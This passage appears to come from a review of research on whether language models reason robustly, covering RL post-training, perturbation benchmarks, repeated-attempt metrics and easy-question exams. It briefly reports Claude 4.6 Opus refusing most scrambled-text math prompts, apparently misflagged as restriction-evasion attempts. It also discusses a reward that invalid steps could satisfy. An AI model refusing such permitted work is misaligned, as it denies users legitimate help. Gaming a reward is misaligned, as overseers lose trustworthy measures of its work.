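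Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also changed the model's mistakes. Before it, the most common error on three-function problems was ignoring that the functions were combined. Afterward, that error disappeared, and the most common one was getting the output of a single function wrong. The model seems to have switched from the wrong method to a noisy version of the right one. The scores only partly support this interpretation. An accuracy of 64% on two functions corresponds to 80% per function, which would give 51% on three functions, but the model got 27%. However, the error rate per function need not stay the same, because later functions work on strings that earlier ones have changed, and these may be longer or stranger.

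The skill also transferred to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning on the string problems raised accuracy on three-number problems from about 17% to 35% for a model that had already learned the basics of Countdown. A model without those basics failed completely.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports a different result with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The problems used arithmetic that wraps around after ten, with made-up symbols in place of numbers. Some gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers taught some models to work forwards, some to work backwards, and some to do both, then trained them on longer problems with reinforcement learning.

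Models that knew both methods learned which one suited each problem, and their accuracy rose from 47% to 96%. Those that knew only the forward method stayed at 11% on problems that asked for the starting number, close to what guessing among eleven possible answers would give. Reinforcement learning did not teach them the backward method, though it could make a known method much more reliable. Models that knew only the backward method went from 39% to 96% on the problems that suited it, but only when reinforcement learning used longer problems than earlier training had.

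Krishnamurthy and colleagues also chained problems together, so that each part required the answer to the one before. If the model had seen two-part chains in fine-tuning, reinforcement learning enabled it to solve longer ones. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. The researchers note that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result.

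The difference may come from how often the models succeeded by chance at the start. This type of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem, and if all of them fail, the training has nothing to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model sometimes got right, and used 50,000 problems with 16 attempts at each. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three to five parts, and used 1,024 problems with eight attempts at each. Nobody has run the two experiments with matching settings, so this explanation is still a guess.

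### Watching a new method form

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) controlled the earlier training as well as the reinforcement learning, so they could see in detail what reinforcement learning added. They first trained a transformer from scratch on an artificial language with replacement rules, such as one that shortens "dff" to "b", and showed it only single replacements. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to a particular symbol. The harder problems were too long to solve one replacement at a time within the limit of 256 tokens.

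On the two hardest levels, the original model solved no problems in 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to compress its existing method by combining several replacements into one. For example, if the rules shorten "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a", it could go directly from "bae" to "a". The token limit makes the contrast look larger than it is, since a model that applied every rule correctly but one at a time would also have scored zero.

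The reward checked only the format and the final symbol, so the model could have earned it with invalid replacements that happened to lead to the correct symbol. Abdulsalam and colleagues checked every step and found that reinforcement learning kept such replacements rare, while rejection fine-tuning produced many. They attribute the difference to how each method treats failed attempts. Rejection fine-tuning discards them and trains the model to copy each successful solution whole, including any invalid steps. Reinforcement learning makes a step less likely if it appears more often in failures than in successes.

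The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logical circuits. They tested the trained model at four levels of difficulty, where the problems again couldn't be solved one step at a time. It solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each level within 16 attempts. Two of its combined steps worked in all 42 test circuits where the researchers checked them, with new variable names each time, which a model that had memorised particular strings couldn't have done. A third combined step, which training had never required, worked in seven of nine circuits.

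### Why the results differ

The training problems have to require the skill that the test measures. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical problems, models trained by reinforcement learning on separate skills often scored above 69% on each, but mostly failed when a problem needed two together. Yuan and colleagues' model also mostly failed to combine functions after training on single ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on two-part problems, in which one part uses the answer to the other. Accuracy on three-part problems rose from 40% to 69% in a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% in one with 30 billion.

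Models also need to learn separate skills before they can learn to combine them. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies to train models to recall memorised facts and to use facts given in the question. Reinforcement learning taught the models to combine the two skills only if fine-tuning had already taught them each one. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that practising single steps wasn't enough. Two of their models saw shortening steps equally often in early training, but only the one that saw them in long runs learned to combine them well later.

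Variety in the training data matters because it removes shortcuts. Leaving out one pair of operations when there are only two creates a perfect pattern that a network can exploit, but no such pattern survives when many functions appear in many combinations. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) tested this idea on models with 4 to 32 billion parameters that wrote short programs. A handful of fine-tuning examples that no shortcut could solve taught the models to combine operations, while ten times as many examples that allowed a shortcut had no effect. Ma and Anand also found that reinforcement learning preserved this ability but didn't extend it to longer combinations, which again conflicts with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

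*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on Countdown could handle more numbers than in training and expressions of new shapes. But they still had trouble with expressions whose complicated part is on the right, such as 50 − (3 × (4 + 7)). This may be because a model that writes from left to right must write the 50 before it has worked out the rest.

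Models also handle new combinations better than new methods. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write programs that simulate moving objects. Its success rate rose from almost zero to 60–70% on unseen combinations, such as a box that both rotates and moves. It stayed near zero on problems that required a different kind of solution, such as finding a path that repeats itself exactly. The paper suggests that programs are unusually easy to combine, because a model can join two working pieces of code without inventing a new strategy.

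## Test problems rewritten

Outside researchers can't choose a commercial model's training data, so they change the test. In a perturbation test, they change a problem in a way that shouldn't affect its difficulty, then check whether the model does as well as it did on the original.

In one problem from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, for a total of 72. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) changed 48 to 30 and "half as many" to "a fifth as many", which makes the total 36. A model that works from the relation between the two months should do equally well on both versions, but one that has only stored the answer 72 will get the new version wrong.

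A steady score doesn't prove that a model reasons robustly. The memoriser from the earlier example knows every three-digit sum, so replacing one three-digit sum with another will never expose it. A falling score doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut either, because there are at least four other explanations:

- The arithmetic may be harder. If Natalia has 4,866 friends, the method is the same, but a noisy procedure has more chances to go wrong.
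- The question may be ambiguous. If it adds that five of the clips were broken, it's unclear whether those five count.
- The change may garble the input. If a typing error turns 48 into 84, the right answer to the question as printed is 126, but the answer key still has 72.
- The model may refuse. Some models decline to answer if the text looks strange enough.

### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. One question is the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of a 100-question test, which they gave to 25 models. They also made versions with extra clauses. In the hardest version of the phone question, the price drops again after 25 minutes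 and there is a discount on large bills. Another variant, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that doesn't affect the answer.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 92% | 72% | 54% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 95% | 89% | 66% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
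| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 81% | 38% | 18% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers suggested that some models had seen the original questions in training, and that models in general try to match a problem to solution steps they have seen before.

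GSM-Symbolic also treated the variation in scores among its 50 versions of the test as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, although every version required the same steps. But the scores of a careless solver with a sound method would vary about as much. If a solver has a 79% chance of getting each question right, its scores on 100-question tests will have a standard deviation of about 4 points, compared with 3 for Gemma2-9B.

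The drops are also uncertain. Each model's original score comes from only 100 questions, so luck can easily move it by 3 or 4 points. The researchers' significance test treated that score as exact. Ivanova and colleagues objected that the original questions are a sample too, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that the results are not statistically significant if the questions are treated that way. The 21 of 25 models that moved in the same direction aren't 21 independent pieces of evidence, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. Some entries in the published results also look mistaken. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned variant scored 50% and 33% on the original questions but have identical scores on the new ones.

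Harder arithmetic probably explains little of the difference. The new versions have somewhat more three-digit answers, but the two models tested on plain arithmetic were nearly perfect at adding numbers of up to four digits.

The extra clauses caused much larger drops in accuracy in the weaker models. The researchers took this as further evidence against formal reasoning, because accuracy fell faster than the number of steps rose. However, a question with three price bands and a discount is harder than one with two price bands, so this part of the study isn't really a perturbation test. The strongest model, o1-preview, did no worse on the longer questions.

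Barker and colleagues automated the rewriting. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, expressed each problem as a formula, chose new numbers and proposed edits to the text. A program then made the edits and computed the new answer. The researchers started from the 1,885 GSM8K questions that GPT-OSS itself had answered correctly, and 732 of the rewritten versions passed their checks. On these, GPT-OSS scored 88%, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 81%, and Gemma4 scored 74%. The paper reports these scores as drops of 12, 19 and 26 points from 100%.

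That starting score is too high for two of the models, because DeepSeek-R1 had answered only 83% of the original GSM8K questions correctly, and Gemma4 only 81%. On the questions GPT-OSS got right, they could have scored at most 88% and 86%. Their real drops were therefore at most about 7 and 12 points, unless the 732 remaining questions were easier than the rest. GPT-OSS started from 100% only because the researchers had removed the questions it got wrong. It got 94% of all the questions right the first time, so if its mistakes were partly random, it might have lost up to 6 points just by answering the same questions again. Repeated runs on the unchanged questions would have provided a fairer baseline.

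On two sets of simpler problems, MAWPS and MultiArith, all three models got between 97% and 100% of the rewritten questions right, so they did not depend on the particular numbers in those problems. GSM8K questions are longer and more varied, so both the models and the automatic rewriting are more likely to make mistakes on them. Nobody checked all the rewritten questions by hand, and some of the answers marked wrong may be reasonable answers to faulty questions.

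### An irrelevant clause

In one GSM-NoOp question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Their size doesn't affect the count, so the total is 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

This looks much more like a shortcut than the small drops with new numbers do. Nearly every number in a school problem is needed, so a model that uses them all will usually be right. The wrong answer this rule produces here, 185, is predictable, and two quite different models gave it. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave models eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause. This barely helped some models, though some weaker ones improved a lot.

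Other questions in the set are less clear. One asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60, which ignores the donation. Both o1-preview and o1-mini subtracted the donated items first and answered $39, a natural reading because the donation sounds like a condition. Another question is harder to misread. It gives current prices, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. o1-preview took 10% off anyway. The overall drop includes errors on both kinds of question, and it isn't known how much of it comes from each.

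Some of these clauses might also mislead people. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that changing the names wouldn't affect a schoolchild who really understood the mathematics, but they report no results from children on any of their versions.

### Unfamiliar rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks rather than rewriting individual questions, and called the results counterfactual tasks. One was adding two-digit numbers in a different base. In base 9, each place is worth nine times the place to its right, so 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. Carrying works the same way in every base, except that the sum at which you carry changes.

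| GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 82% | 23% | 100% | 38% | 63% |
| Writing out steps | 60% | 39% | 98% | 57% | 74% |
| Writing out steps after 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88% | 99.9% | 87% | 89% |

GPT-4 mostly understood what the bases meant. When asked for the number after a given one in base 9, it was right 90% of the time. It added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. This suggests that familiarity mattered, since there is no obvious reason for addition to be so much harder in base 9 than in base 8.

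Wu and colleagues emphasise that the worked examples didn't close the gap completely, but how much they helped also matters. There are thousands of two-digit sums in base 9, so GPT-4 can't have learned them all from 16 examples. It must already have had most of a method for adding in other bases, which it mostly failed to use until it saw examples. The remaining errors could come from a noisy procedure or from a shortcut, and the accuracy figures don't show which.

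In a chess task, the models judged whether the first four moves of a game were legal when the knights and bishops had swapped starting places. In ordinary chess, White can begin by moving a knight to the square f3. After the swap, neither knight can reach f3 in one move, though one of them can reach g3. GPT-4 judged 88% of ordinary openings correctly and 54% of the altered ones, where guessing would give 50%. It still answered every question about the pieces' starting positions correctly. GPT-4's accuracy at predicting a program's output fell from 74% in Python to 25% in an invented language that was identical except that it numbered list items from one instead of zero.

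Wu and colleagues tried to match the difficulty of the familiar and altered tasks, but they acknowledge that this isn't always possible. Base 11 has an extra digit, for instance, and sums in base 9 tend to be slightly longer. They expect, but didn't test, that people could adapt to the new rules given enough time, though perhaps not under time pressure. People would probably also make more mistakes in base 9, where they would have to resist the memorised fact that 7 + 5 is 12. Some drop is therefore compatible with robust reasoning, but GPT-4's near-chance performance on altered chess is hard to explain as carelessness. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can both reason and recite. Models that did better on the familiar tasks usually did better on the altered ones too.

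### Scrambled text

The models in these studies are now old. For newer ones, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, used much more difficult problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. They left the mathematics alone and disguised the text in 13 ways:

- Three changes affect the meanings of words. One inserts "not not" before numbers and adjectives, one replaces words with their opposites, and one wraps words in meaningless symbols. For the last two, the prompt includes a list of the substitutions.
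- Three changes mix the problem with a second one, alternating between them by line, word or character.
- Three changes reverse the order of the sentences, the words, or the letters in each word, so that "the least prime number" becomes "eht tsael emirp rebmun".
- Four changes lay the text out in a pattern, such as a zigzag, the edge of a rectangle, or a "snake" in which every second line runs backwards.

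In every version except "not not", the prompt explained how the text had been changed, and the model had to restore the original problem before solving it.

The loss of accuracy varied widely among the eight models. Averaged over all the changes, GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. The five open-weight models generally lost much more, up to 54%, with Nemotron-7B losing 53% and Qwen3-30B losing 47%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer most of the prompts with scrambled characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged these prompts as attempts to get around its restrictions, which would make the drop unrelated to its mathematical ability.

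The open-weight models did fairly well when the changes affected the meanings of words, but badly when they broke words into separate characters. Tokenization is probably much of the reason, because scrambling a common word replaces its usual one or two tokens with unfamiliar fragments. On the 2024 problems, Qwen3 solved 16% when the snake ran along the rows and about 1% when it ran up and down the columns. Gemini solved 99% and 65%, respectively.

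A model that can't decode the text never reaches the mathematics, so these results don't show that the open-weight models had only memorised ways to solve competition problems. Some of them also used much of their 32,000-token limit on decoding. Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on the rectangle problems without solving any. The results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini are easier to interpret, because a model that depended on the familiar wording of AIME problems would have done badly, and these two mostly didn't.

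The researchers say the changes are trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they report no human results. Most people would take a while to decode a paragraph from a zigzag and might make copying errors.

To separate decoding from reasoning, Golikov and colleagues also gave the models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last answer. All the open-weight models they tested became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew, while the closed models declined less. In the models whose attention they measured, 10–16% of attention in the middle and late layers still went to the earlier problems while the model solved the last one. The researchers think this attention interferes with solving the last problem and causes the decline. The measurement is consistent with that, but they didn't test whether accuracy recovers when the attention to earlier problems is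 removed.

### Typing errors

Typing errors are a more realistic way to corrupt a question. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) altered one word in ten by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent characters. It also tested filler words such as "um".

The fillers made almost no difference to the four small open-weight models in the main study, but the typing errors did. The typing errors also affected GPT-5.4. With reasoning turned off, it got 97% of the original GSM8K questions right, 93% with wrong keys and 82% with swapped characters. With reasoning turned on, it got 96%, 87% and 73%. Surprisingly, reasoning didn't help, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that it makes models more fragile. But they used only 100 questions from each set, so the difference between the 15-point and 23-point drops with swapped characters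 could be due to chance.

Part of the drop comes from questions whose correct answer changed. A swap can turn 48 into 84, and no reader could tell that the number used to be 48. In the open-weight models, swaps that hit a number turned a right answer into a wrong one 77% of the time, compared with 33% for swaps that hit only words. The 77% includes cases in which the model correctly solved the altered question. The 33% is better evidence of fragility, because most people could still read the damaged words.

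In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues added typing errors to questions that contained an irrelevant sentence. Errors in the part needed for the answer lowered accuracy by 21 points, while the same amount of damage to the irrelevant sentence lowered it by about 2.5 points. The errors seem to have lowered accuracy by removing information the models needed, rather than by making the text look unfamiliar.

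### "None of the other answers"

Researchers can also rewrite the answers to a multiple-choice question. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. For example, a question about the capital of Australia might offer Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and "None of the other answers". A model that has learned to associate the question with "Canberra" can no longer select that word.

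One study tested models from 2023 to early 2025 on rewritten questions from MMLU, a public test covering 57 subjects, and from Spanish university entrance exams that had never been public. On the English MMLU questions, rewriting lowered o3-mini's score from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 66% to 9%.

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that "None of the others" is usually wrong in the exams that models learn from, in which case avoiding it is a shortcut. On average, the models lost 57% of their original accuracy on the public questions and 50% on the private ones, which may mean that they had seen some of the public questions in training.

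But the change also makes the questions harder. Someone who half remembers the capital of Australia may recognise Canberra in a list, but if Canberra is missing, they have to be confident that Sydney is wrong. Students would probably lose marks too, and without their results it is hard to say how large a drop is excessive. A later account of the work, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026), reports that a model's size was a poor guide to how much its score fell, but that the scores of recent models trained to reason fell much less.

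### Does robustness follow mastery?

Many of these results fit the idea that models become robust on a task once they are good at it. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine open-weight models and six sets of questions. They asked each question in 24 ways, changing the wording, the examples in the prompt or the temperature, or adding random characters. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

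Accuracy explained 92% of the variation in this measure. When the models had to decide whether a film reviewer liked the film, they were 95–97% accurate and fully consistent on 81–94% of the questions. If their mistakes had been scattered at random, they would have been fully consistent on only 33–54%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends mainly on how well a model has mastered the task, and that researchers may not need to work on robustness separately.

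Measuring consistency detects noise well but can miss a shortcut completely, so a consistent model may not be reasoning robustly. The neighbour-checker gives the same wrong answer, 302, to 147 + 255 however anyone phrases the question, so it would count as robust on every three-digit sum. The careless adder also gets 91% of those sums right, but it would give the same answer 24 times in a row on only about 11% of them.

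The other studies provide a further check because they report accuracy before and after a change. With new names and numbers in the questions, models with higher original scores again lost less accuracy. The four models that scored at least 93% on the original GSM8K questions lost an average of 1.3 points, while the eight that scored between 80% and 92% lost between 4 and 8 points each. These differences are subject to the same statistical doubts as before.

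The pattern does not hold for other changes. The same four models scored between 92% and 95% with new names and numbers, but the irrelevant clause lowered their scores by 15 to 38 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were almost equally accurate on MMLU, but "None of the other answers" lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 46 points and GPT-4o's by 26. GPT-5.4 answered nearly all GSM8K problems correctly but still had trouble with swapped characters, although some of those swaps changed the correct answer. Even the study's own data include exceptions. On a set of yes/no reading questions, two versions of GPT-OSS differed by only one point in accuracy, but the larger was fully consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

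Ashury-Tahan and colleagues limit their claim to light changes that preserve the meaning, and they tested no closed models. Within those limits, the claim looks mostly right. The clearest exceptions involve changes that require an extra skill, such as ignoring a misleading number or rejecting every answer option. A model can master school arithmetic without that skill, so a near-perfect score on the original questions suggests it will handle a paraphrase, but not necessarily an irrelevant clause.

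## Simple questions asked repeatedly and in several versions

If a model gets a rewritten question wrong once, the error could be due to chance or a systematic problem. Researchers can find out which by asking the same question many times, and then asking slightly different versions of it. Easy questions are useful here because difficulty is unlikely to explain a failure on them.

Two scores summarise repeated attempts. Pass@*k*, which came up in the dispute about reinforcement learning, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. Pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* are right. If the attempts are independent and each is right with probability *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^*k* is *p*ᵏ. A model that is right 97% of the time on every question therefore has a pass^4 of 0.97⁴, or about 88.5%.

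The result changes if the failures cluster on certain questions. All three of these models are right 97% of the time on a single try:

| Where the failures fall | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly on all questions | over 99.99% | 88.5% |
| On 6% of questions, each right half the time | 99.6% | 94.4% |
| On 3% of questions, each always wrong | 97% | 97% |

A noisy procedure applied to equally hard questions would produce results like those in the first row, while a shortcut or a missing piece of knowledge would produce results like those in the last. A model that uses a shortcut can therefore have a high pass^*k*, as the neighbour-checker does, but pass@*k* helps to distinguish a shortcut from a noisy procedure. On three-digit sums, the neighbour-checker's pass@4 remains at 91%, while the careless adder's is nearly 100%.

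A high pass@*k* can mislead too if the answers are easy to guess. Random guessing among four options will produce the right answer at least once in four tries 68% of the time, and at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time.

### Alice's brother

Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, put this question to several dozen models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. They used four versions, which they called variations of the "Alice in Wonderland" problem:

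| Version | Brothers | Sisters | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Most of the models got fewer than 40% of their answers right, and several never got one right. GPT-4 averaged 48%, but its accuracy depended heavily on the version. In 60 attempts at each, it was right almost every time on version 4 and almost never on version 3. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus had somewhat higher averages, but their accuracy also varied widely between versions. The pattern was much the same whether the prompt asked for careful thought or only the answer.

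Chance can't explain swings of this size. If a careless solver is right 48% of the time, its scores over 60 attempts would have a standard deviation of about 6 points. The result is therefore much harder to dismiss than the small drops that Mirzadeh and colleagues found with new names and numbers.

The swings may exaggerate the underlying difference, however. Nezhurina and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.1, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the tenth power. If the answer depends on one choice between two tokens, a model that would pick the right one 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 will pick it 98% of the time at 0.1, while a 40% chance will fall to 2%. The researchers report that other settings didn't change the main pattern. The underlying difference also still needs explaining, since the numbers of brothers and sisters shouldn't affect whether a model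 counts Alice as one of her brothers' sisters.

To check that the models had the basic skills the problem requires, the researchers kept the first sentence and changed the question. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last question requires the same sum as the original, the number of sisters plus one. The swings in accuracy between versions mostly disappeared, even in models that had scored close to zero on the original. The failures therefore didn't come from trouble reading the numbers, adding them or knowing that Alice is a girl.

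None of these controls requires the model to take the brother's point of view and count Alice among his sisters, which is the step that seems to cause the trouble. Even if that step is hard for these models, that wouldn't explain why GPT-4 nearly always managed it in one version and nearly never in another, because it is equally hard in all four.

It looks as though GPT-4 and the other better models had a correct method, but something irrelevant in the question determined whether they used it. When they were right, their written reasoning was usually right as well. If GPT-4 had just repeated the number of sisters in the question, it would have failed every version, and mere carelessness would have affected all of them about equally. It is unclear what the irrelevant feature was, because the versions differ both in their numbers and in whether the brothers or the sisters come first, and four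 versions are too few to separate these. Nezhurina and colleagues name the lack of variety as a key limitation.

A majority vote wouldn't have fixed the failures, because the most common answer on the bad versions was wrong. This is one sign of a shortcut, though a weaker one at such a low temperature.

### New versions and reasoning models

The researchers published the problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out the next month and answered nearly every version correctly, including one with Bob in place of Alice. The researchers then tried a version it could not have seen. Alice and Bob are sister and brother. Alice has three sisters and Bob has six brothers. How many brothers does Alice have? The answer is again seven, but Claude's accuracy collapsed for some sets of numbers.

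Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original problem had leaked into Claude's training data. To show that leakage could produce results like Claude's, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most of the original versions but stayed poor on the one with Alice and Bob. This doesn't establish that leakage caused Claude's results. The problem had only a few weeks to reach Anthropic's training data, and the new version may be harder because it divides the information between two people.

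For reasoning models, the researchers switched to problems that had circulated less. In one, called Friends, Alice has three male and six female friends, who are all friends with each other and have no other friends. The question is how many female friends one of the male friends has. The scores below are averages over versions of the problem with different numbers, shown next to the same models' results on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition.

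| Model | AIME 2024 | Friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama-70B | 70% | 54% |
| o1-mini | 64% | 53% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen-32B | 73% | 0.3% |

The distilled models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought. One of them could solve nearly three-quarters of the problems in a hard competition but almost none of these puzzles. Its accuracy on the puzzles didn't vary much because it got so few right to begin with.

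Reasoning models did better on average than conventional ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. But the scores of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, s1.1-32B and several others still varied widely with the numbers in the questions, seemingly regardless of whether developers had trained them with reinforcement learning or only on examples of reasoning. The exceptions were two closed models from OpenAI, o1-preview and o3-mini, which scored higher and varied much less. The researchers couldn't rule out that these two had been trained on similar problems.

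All of these models are at least a year and a half old, and anyone training a model since May 2024 could have included the original problem in the training data. Testing current models requires new questions, preferably ones that stay private.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 recent models from several companies on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model is shown a row of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it is shown a neon sign and must name the colour of the third letter of each word. Most of the questions are private, so a model is unlikely to have learned the answers in training.

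The questions come in 136 families, each with a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Kelly and colleagues call this measure family pass^4.

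The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average family pass^4 was 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% correctly on a single try and passing 92.4% of families. Faisal reports that Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of families and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%. The weakest model passed 18.6% of families.

Kelly and colleagues present the 85.8% as a sign of unreliability, and it is one for someone who wants to automate a task. But it is much higher than it would be if errors were random. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes errors at random should get all 16 answers right in only 61% of families. For Astra, the figure would be 70%, but it is actually 92.4%. At its error rate, Astra gives about 48 wrong answers in one round of 16 attempts per family, and they fall in only about ten of the 136 families.

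So the errors cluster, with four or five wrong answers out of 16 in an affected family. Astra could be getting one of the four versions wrong every time, as GPT-4 did with Alice's brother, which would look like a shortcut. Or it could be getting all four versions wrong now and then because the skill they share is unreliable. That would look like a noisy procedure with more chances to go wrong on some tasks than on others. For instance, counting the objects in a crowded picture takes more steps than reading one word. Accuracy on each version could separate these explanations, but the family scores can't.

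The top five models also had a family pass@4 of 100%, meaning that they solved every family at least once. If solving a family requires a right answer to each of its four versions, these models answered every version correctly at least once, which would favour noise as the explanation for their errors. If one right answer anywhere in the family is enough, the 100% is little evidence either way.

### Questions chosen because models failed

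In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues tested each candidate seed question for the exam four times on five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong. They also required "shock value", meaning that a failure had to look absurd for a model that can do advanced mathematics.

This means the scores don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general, and the failure rate on a random sample is probably lower. The filter was fairly loose, though. With 20 attempts per question, five models that each made random errors 3% of the time would have produced at least one error on 46% of the candidates. The newest models also weren't on the panel, so the questions weren't selected using their errors. But GPT-6.2 Astra may still share weaknesses with GPT-5.5, which would make the exam harder for it than one made of unselected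 questions.

The selection matters more for claims about clustering. Questions that at least one model had failed are more likely to contain whatever causes models to fail, so we should expect some families to have many errors. Comparing the seeds with their variations would be a partial check, because Kelly and colleagues describe the filter as applying to the seeds. If the models did much better on the variations, selection would account for a good part of the failures.

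### Misreading a picture

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 31% of all wrong answers involved a misjudged position, direction or path, and 23% a miscount of objects. But 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include a picture, so visual errors would make up most of the errors even if pictures were only slightly harder than text. The split implies that a question with a picture was about twice as likely to be answered wrongly as one without. With the same split, a model that got 3% of all questions wrong would get at most about 2% of the text questions wrong.

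A model that mistakes a green letter for a blue one and then lists the colours in the right order has applied the right method to the wrong input. This is a real failure, but it is closer to misreading than to bad reasoning. The scrambled competition problems also made the two hard to tell apart. Researchers could separate them here by replacing the picture with a written list of its contents and asking the same question again. If the errors disappear, they came from misreading the picture.

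Consistent with this, Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbol manipulation. The reason may be that a visual detail is already lost or wrong when the reasoning starts, and further steps can't restore it. With text, the model can reread the question and check its work.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has failed at perception or at reasoning. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes a test of what people infer from a scene without much thought. One photograph shows people around an aircraft in a hangar, and the question is whether they are visitors or crew. The open access panels show that they are crew. Elorian put the question three times each to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and they chose visitors every time. They may have missed the panels,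 or seen them and drawn no conclusion.

Three models from different companies gave the same wrong answer nine times out of nine. This is too consistent to be random noise and suggests a shared shortcut, perhaps the assumption that people standing around an aircraft on display are usually visitors. But Elorian presumably picked its examples because they are striking, and some of the errors are small. For example, when asked which side of a painting a traveller had entered from, the models chose the lower left, while the intended answer was the bottom edge.

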